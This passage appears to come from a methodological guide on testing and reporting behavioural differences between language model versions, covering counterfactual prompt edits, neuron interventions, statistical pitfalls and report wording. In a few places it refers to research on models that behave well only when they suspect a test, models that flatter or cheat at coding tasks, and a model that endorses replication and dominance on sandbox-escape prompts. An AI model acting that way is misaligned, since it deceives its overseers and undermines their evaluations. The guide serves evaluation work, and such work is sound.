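None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. These results are for Gemma as the target, but the tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. The tools did change some of the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited factor and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found the causal link stated explicitly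 for only three.

Karvonen and colleagues note that the test is only a proxy for the cases where people need these tools, since anyone who can sample the model could run the edit themselves, and that its behaviours are simpler than those in safety reports. They also excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, one of them adds that the tools seem most promising where a clean edit is hard to design, such as when testing whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Until the tools do better on claims that people can check, the researchers would treat causal claims based on them as "suggestive evidence".

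A later result suggests that a model's internals may still hold useful information. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour, partly on edits generated with CHIVE's method. On five tests for misbehaviour such as flattery and cheating at coding tasks, the trained model had an average AUC of 0.907. An outside model that read the transcripts reached 0.828, and an activation oracle reached 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data reached at most 0.684, so the advantage probably comes from sharing weights with the model being tested. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of edits, so it is unclear whether the advantage extends to questions about causes.

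### Intervention tests on neurons

Researchers who describe internal features encountered the gap between prediction and cause earlier. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored well in GPT-4's own assessment. The neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted only 50% of the texts that activated the neurons.

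The researchers then replaced a neuron's value while the model completed "The year after 2023 is", using the value the neuron has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions pointed to had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the weak effect was partly due to the descriptions. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

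*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes features by their effect on the output as well as by the inputs that activate them. For example, one feature responds to text about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war". Descriptions based on inputs were generally better at predicting when a feature is active, those based on outputs were better at predicting its effect, and combining them worked best. A label can still mislead about both activation and effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" has more to do with the letters "coff". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that changing a feature can have different effects in different contexts, so one successful intervention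 isn't enough to establish what the feature does.

### Edits that change several things

Rewriting a prompt in a calm tone can easily change more than its tone. If a user writes "I'm terrified, I took two of these pills and my heart is racing", a calm version may leave out the racing heart, which is a reason for a warning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to generate edits to test what influences decisions about loans and job applicants. A judge that checked the edits for unintended changes removed 42% of the candidate factors.

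Small edits are safer, and testing each factor with several different edits is better than relying on one. The company can remove the worried phrases from some prompts and add them to calm ones. It can also make a control edit of similar size that keeps the tone, such as rewording the question in an equally worried way. If the control edit also lowers the rate of warnings, the original result may have come from rewording in general.

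*RATE* (2024), a method for finding out what reward models (which score answers during training) respond to, deals with side effects by rewriting twice. If the method were applied to prompts, a model would rewrite the worried text as a calm one, then rewrite the calm one as a worried one. The company would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites should then share incidental changes such as tidier grammar, and both should lack the racing heart unless the second rewrite happens to restore it.

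### Behaviour that fades without an edit

If a screener flags a behaviour because it is unusually frequent in one sample, regression to the mean will tend to make it less frequent in the next, even if nobody edits the prompt. Suppose a behaviour has a true rate of 20% on each of 10,000 prompts, and the screener samples ten responses to each and flags the prompts where the behaviour appears in at least half. About 330 prompts will be flagged, with an average rate of 52%. On a second sample, their rate will be about 20% again, so an edit that has no effect will seem to have cut it by about 32 percentage points. With 30 responses per prompt, only about two of the 10,000 prompts would meet the same threshold.

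Readers should therefore check whether the researchers resampled the original prompt. Karvonen and colleagues calculate the original rate from the same responses that the screener read, and do not describe collecting new ones. This probably matters little for their evaluation claims, which rest on 30 responses per rate and a 50-point threshold. Edits that have little effect also provide a rough check on the original rate. Gemma still made its error in 93% of responses when the agent showed it the function alone, so the original 87% was not due to chance. The problem is more serious for their training data, where each rate comes from ten responses.

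The company can easily avoid this problem by collecting new responses to both the unedited and the edited prompt, and comparing only those.

### Tests that can only confirm

An agent that chooses its own experiments may choose ones that its hypothesis is bound to pass. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) measured this with a guessing game based on a 1960 psychology experiment. A model sees three items that share a hidden property, proposes further sets of three, and learns whether each set fits. The first three items come from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, while the hidden property is broader, such as being an animal. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests only more vertebrates will always be told that they fit. To discover that its guess is too narrow, it has to propose a set that includes something like an insect.

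Twelve models played 100 games each. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the property in 75% of its games and the weakest, GPT-5-Nano, in 12%. Three of the reasoning models used confirming tests 24% to 39% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, those that used a larger share of confirming tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.779). Part of this correlation comes from the design of the games, which reward tests outside the current guess. When a guess is too broad, it takes a confirming test to expose it. Newer models may do better.

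Hypotheses about prompts are often too narrow in the same way. If Gemma's agent had believed that the words "max" and "min" caused the error, it could have renamed them to neutral letters many times without learning anything new. Trying "upper" and "lower" was the informative test because the error remained common, which showed that the cause was broader than those two words. The company can require its agent to state before each experiment what result would count against the hypothesis, and to include some prompts that lack the named cause. To test whether medicine names trigger the warnings, for example, the agent should also try worried questions that mention no medicine.

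### Repeating the edit on fresh prompts

Thirty responses to one edited prompt show only how the edit affects responses to that prompt, and the agent may have tried 15 edits before it found one that worked. To support a general hypothesis, the company has to write the edit as an instruction, such as "remove expressions of worry and keep everything else", and apply it to prompts the agent has never seen.

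Arcuschin and colleagues edited prompts to test whether proposed factors affected a model's decisions. For each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), a model read 30 inputs and proposed factors that might sway decisions. The researchers tested the factors on between 766 and 2,500 inputs, creating one copy of each input with the factor and one without. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs where the decision differs between the two copies. If the factor has no effect, these differences should go in either direction equally often.

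The same test works for a single version in the running example. Suppose that on 100 fresh health prompts, the new version gives a warning only for the worried wording in 24 cases and only for the calm wording in 8. The test ignores the other 68, where the two wordings give the same result. If tone had no effect, the chance of a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would be about 0.0035. To test whether tone explains the difference between the two versions, the company can calculate how much the edit changes the gap between the new and old versions on each prompt, then run a permutation test that swaps the labels "worried" and "calm" within prompts.

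Testing many prompts can also reveal much smaller effects. When Arcuschin and colleagues changed one sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value below one in a million. CHIVE would count a claimed cause as false if it had an effect of that size on a single prompt, but the same effect would change many decisions if a bank used the model.

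The edits also show which causes transfer between tasks. Gender and race had effects in all three tasks, but the effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing did not consistently carry over. The company can likewise repeat its own edit in other subsets. If calm wording also closes the gap on law prompts, tone probably explains why the warnings hypothesis transferred from health to law.

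The company can also make the opposite edit by adding worry to travel prompts, on which the two versions differed little. If the new version then warns much more often than the old one, the behaviour does not depend on a health or legal topic. If the edit makes no difference, tone may matter only when the topic is also serious. Either result gives the company a more accurate hypothesis, which it has to test on prompts that played no part in suggesting it.

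## Turning a passed test into a stated finding

A hypothesis that passes a check still has to become a sentence in a report, and people often write a stronger sentence than the check supports:

| Check passed | Justified statement | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery data | It fits the examples that suggested it | The model behaves this way |
| Held-out test | On similar prompts, it helps the judge tell the versions apart | Every clause is true |
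| Correction for multiple tests | On average, at most 5% of the accepted hypotheses are false | This hypothesis is 95% certain |
| Checks on the judge | The errors tested for, such as a bias towards length, do not explain the scores | The judge is right about every answer |
| Another subset | The difference also appears there | It appears everywhere |
| Edits to fresh prompts | Changing this factor changes the behaviour on such prompts | This factor is the only cause |

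The 5% describes the whole list of accepted hypotheses, not any single one.

### Long hypotheses with one true clause

Pope and colleagues allow their proposer about 100 words per hypothesis, which is enough for half a dozen separate claims. One hypothesis, from prompts about narcissism, was that the retrained model often shows its reasoning step by step, defines terms and brings in cultural ideas such as the "Chinese Dream". It had an AUC of 0.90. A judge can recognise step-by-step reasoning in responses that never mention the Chinese Dream, so the high AUC is no evidence for the claim about cultural ideas. The researchers acknowledge that a hypothesis can pass even if some of its claims are inaccurate, and that their test favours hypotheses that combine several cues.

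Suppose the hypothesis is "the new version adds warnings more often, sounds more formal and cites more sources", and only the clause about warnings is true. Suppose that clause would have an AUC of 0.72 if tested alone, and that the judge's score for the whole sentence is the average of three independent, normally distributed scores, one per clause. The two false clauses add noise but no difference between the versions, so the AUC of the whole sentence is about 0.63. With 100 judgments, the sentence would pass a single test at the 0.05 level about 73% of the time, even though two of its three clauses are false.

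The remedy is to split the sentence and test each clause. The company can claim the whole sentence only if every clause passes at the 0.05 level. It can instead report whichever clauses pass, but then it has to count every clause as a separate hypothesis when it corrects for multiple tests. It should split the sentence before the held-out test, because a decision to split it after it passes would depend on the held-out data.

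A language model can split a compound claim into simple ones. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a fact-checking system, does this and produces a logical formula that connects the simple claims. For the claim that a policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024, the formula requires all the parts to hold. The system also lists any causal links in the claim, which would help with a hypothesis such as "the new version adds more warnings because of its safety training". Comparing the two versions' answers cannot test whether safety training is the cause.

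Short statements also seem to be easier to judge. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) had models decide whether a picture supports a sentence. When models judged whole sentences, accuracy was 0.774 for sentences with one clause and 0.637 for sentences with four or more. But judging each clause independently did worse than the other methods on sentences with two or more clauses, possibly because some clauses lose their meaning outside the sentence. Each clause therefore has to make sense by itself, and someone should compare the list of clauses with the original sentence before the test.

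Splitting does not help with a vague statement. "Produces better responses" is a single clause, but the judge has to decide what "better" means and may settle on "longer". If the hypothesis passes, readers learn only that the judge preferred one version's answers.

Shortening a hypothesis can also change its AUC. Pope and colleagues wrote condensed versions of 16 hypotheses by hand and had the judge score them. Twelve had a lower AUC than the original and four had a higher one. The AUC of the narcissism hypothesis fell from 0.90 to 0.75. An AUC therefore applies only to the exact wording the judge received, and a company that rewrites a hypothesis for its readers has to test the new wording.

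### Summaries that nobody has tested

Few people will read 100 accepted hypotheses, so Pope and colleagues give the whole list to a language model, which groups the hypotheses into themes and cites the ones behind each theme. The judge never scores these themes. The researchers call this step "purely descriptive" and suggest testing the themes in future work.

One theme in the summary for the model made to forget Harry Potter shows the risk. The theme, "Offensive or threatening content appears", is listed under safety and cites a single hypothesis. That hypothesis is mostly about the original model discussing Guitar Hero and Western musicians while the altered model turns to legal gossip and K-pop, but it also mentions one offensive, threatening quotation in the responses that the proposer read. It passed with an AUC of 0.572, which fell to 0.519 on other groups of prompts. One quotation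 can hardly account for that result, so the test provides almost no evidence that the altered model makes more threats. Madras and colleagues warn against inferring a pattern of behaviour from a single example in this way.

Themes can also omit the limits of the hypotheses they cite. Another theme is that the model with ten overwritten facts more often endorses replication and dominance. One of the six hypotheses behind it came from prompts about escaping a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Its AUC was 0.584 on those prompts and 0.492 on others, so it did not transfer, but the theme does not include this limit.

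Language models also tend to overgeneralise when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models available by March 2025. They looked for three changes that make a result sound broader:

- dropping a quantity, so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients"
- changing the past tense to the present
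- turning a description into a recommendation.

For medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more common. The Claude models did not generalise significantly more than the abstracts they summarised, and newer models may do better.

Asking another model to check the summary may not solve the problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including those without quantities, higher than laypeople and experts did.

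A company should therefore treat each theme as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh prompts. Testing costs about nine cents per hypothesis in Pope and colleagues' pipeline. If the company doesn't run these tests, it should label the summary as untested and print the supporting hypotheses and their AUCs beside each theme.

### Frequency, accuracy and acceptance rate

An AUC does not measure how often a behaviour occurs, so Kempf and colleagues, in their February 2026 comparison of clustering and sparse autoencoders, give each hypothesis a frequency and an accuracy. Frequency is the share of held-out prompts on which the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, finds the behaviour. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis. They used 1,000 WildChat prompts for discovery and another 500 for testing. They gave the judge the two responses in random order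 and did not reveal which model the hypothesis named.

They also report an acceptance rate, the share of proposed hypotheses that the judge confirms on the discovery data. This rate describes the proposer rather than any one hypothesis. It is only a consistency check, because the proposer wrote the hypotheses to fit those same examples. In the clustering method, Gemini 2.5 Flash both noted the original differences between responses and judged the hypotheses, so it could make the same mistake in both roles.

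Earlier work by Jiang and colleagues used a single score, the difference between how often the judge found the behaviour in each set of responses. In Kempf and colleagues' notation, the equivalent is

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears on every prompt, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, gets the same score. The first is a rare but clear difference and the second is a faint tendency, so a report should give both how often the behaviour appears and the share of those cases in which the predicted model shows it.

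Here are some of the hypotheses, with results on the 500 held-out prompts. The retrained model is the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and the preview is the newer release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Retrained model gives advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against best practice | 96.5% | 17.2% |
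| Retrained model uses more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects, and promotes aggressive strategies | 82.4% | 3.4% |
| Retrained model gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Preview uses clear formatting, headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The accuracy in the first row is based on only 17 verdicts, so its 95% range runs from about 80% to 100%. This result does not mean that the retrained model always gives harmful advice.

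The second hypothesis is five times as frequent as the first, probably because the "or" includes advice that is unusual but not harmful. A report that gave 17.2% as the rate of harmful advice would be badly wrong.

The third hypothesis combines a claim about pronouns with one about aggressive strategies. Nearly every answer contains pronouns, so a frequency of 3.4% suggests that the judge relied mainly on the aggressive strategies. The retrained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, so it is very unlikely to use more pronouns in total, though it might use more per sentence.

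Kempf and colleagues checked the hypothesis about tables with a text search, which found tables in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, a gap of 13.2 percentage points. The judge's verdicts favoured the preview on 55 prompts and the stable release on two, a net difference of 10.6 points. The two differences are close enough to suggest that the judge was responding to tables and not to general neatness.

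### What a failed search can support

Both methods missed the retrained Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender. The model does assume the user is a woman when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 discovery prompts seemed likely to reveal this. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 responses to each of these prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of each model's responses, and the difference between the models was not significant. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

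The judge was also inconsistent. It classified one packing guide with advice "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another with the same phrase as neutral.

The justified statement is that the search found no such difference on WildChat prompts. "The model makes no assumption about gender" would be false.

### Too narrow or too broad

Kempf and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and frequency: narrower statements are easier to verify but apply to fewer answers. The two hypotheses about the preview's formatting fit this pattern. The trade-off is not strict, since the hypothesis about shorter answers is both broad and accurate.

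A statement such as "uses the pipe character more often" can be true but too trivial to matter, while "produces better responses" is too broad for a developer to act on. Accuracy is not enough to choose how specific a statement should be. For example, the hypothesis about pipes and hyphens in table syntax had an accuracy of 95.7%, almost the same as "uses tables".

A practical solution is to name the behaviour at a level a reader could act on and give the narrow count as evidence, as in "The preview uses tables more often (13.9% of answers, compared with 0.7%)". Jiang and colleagues similarly attach a number to each difference, such as 20 percentage points for Grok-4's tendency to clarify ambiguities.

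### What a report should contain

A reader needs the following information to judge a finding:

- **Numbers proposed and tested:** how many hypotheses the proposer wrote, how many the company dropped before the held-out test, and how many passed.
- **Split:** where the prompts came from, how many were discovery and held-out data, and how the company kept related prompts together.
- **Judge:** the model, its exact instructions, what it could see, and how well it agreed with people.
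- **Correction:** the method, the target error rate, and which tests it covered.
- **Effect size:** the AUC, or frequency and accuracy, with a range, from data that played no part in choosing the hypothesis.
- **Results by subset:** every subset tested, including those with no clear difference.
- **Controls and failures:** the results of placebos, same-model comparisons and planted behaviours, and the hypotheses that failed.

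Kempf and colleagues provide much of this, including the judge's full instructions and the behaviour they missed. They do not report significance tests for individual hypotheses or a correction for multiple tests. This matters little for the 17 unanimous verdicts on harmful advice. But the hypothesis about pronouns had 14 verdicts in its favour and three against, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006. That would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the 40 hypotheses the autoencoder method generated.

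### Wording the warnings hypothesis

An overstated version of the running example's finding might be:

> The new version is more cautious and warns users about risks, so it is safer for medical questions.

"More cautious" could include refusing requests or hedging, and the company tested neither. The first half names no topic, so readers will assume that it applies to every topic. The results don't support "safer" either, because the extra warnings may be unnecessary and no test measured harm to users.

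The company can instead report the difference in rates. If the judge answered yes or no for each response, the gap between the two versions' rates is twice the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5. The AUCs of 0.72 on health and 0.70 on law then correspond to gaps of 44 and 40 percentage points. A justified version would be:

> On prompts the proposer had not seen, the judge found warnings more often in the new version's answers than in the old version's. The difference was about 44 percentage points on health questions (95% range 22 to 66) and 40 points on legal questions (18 to 62). Tests on travel, history, coding and creative writing found no clear difference but could not rule out a small one.

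The company should add that the 44 points are probably a little too high, because it accepted the hypothesis on the same health data. It should replace the figure once it has scored new health prompts. It can also report that rewriting worried health questions in a calm tone reduced the gap to 6 points, but it can't say the same about legal questions until it repeats the edit on them.
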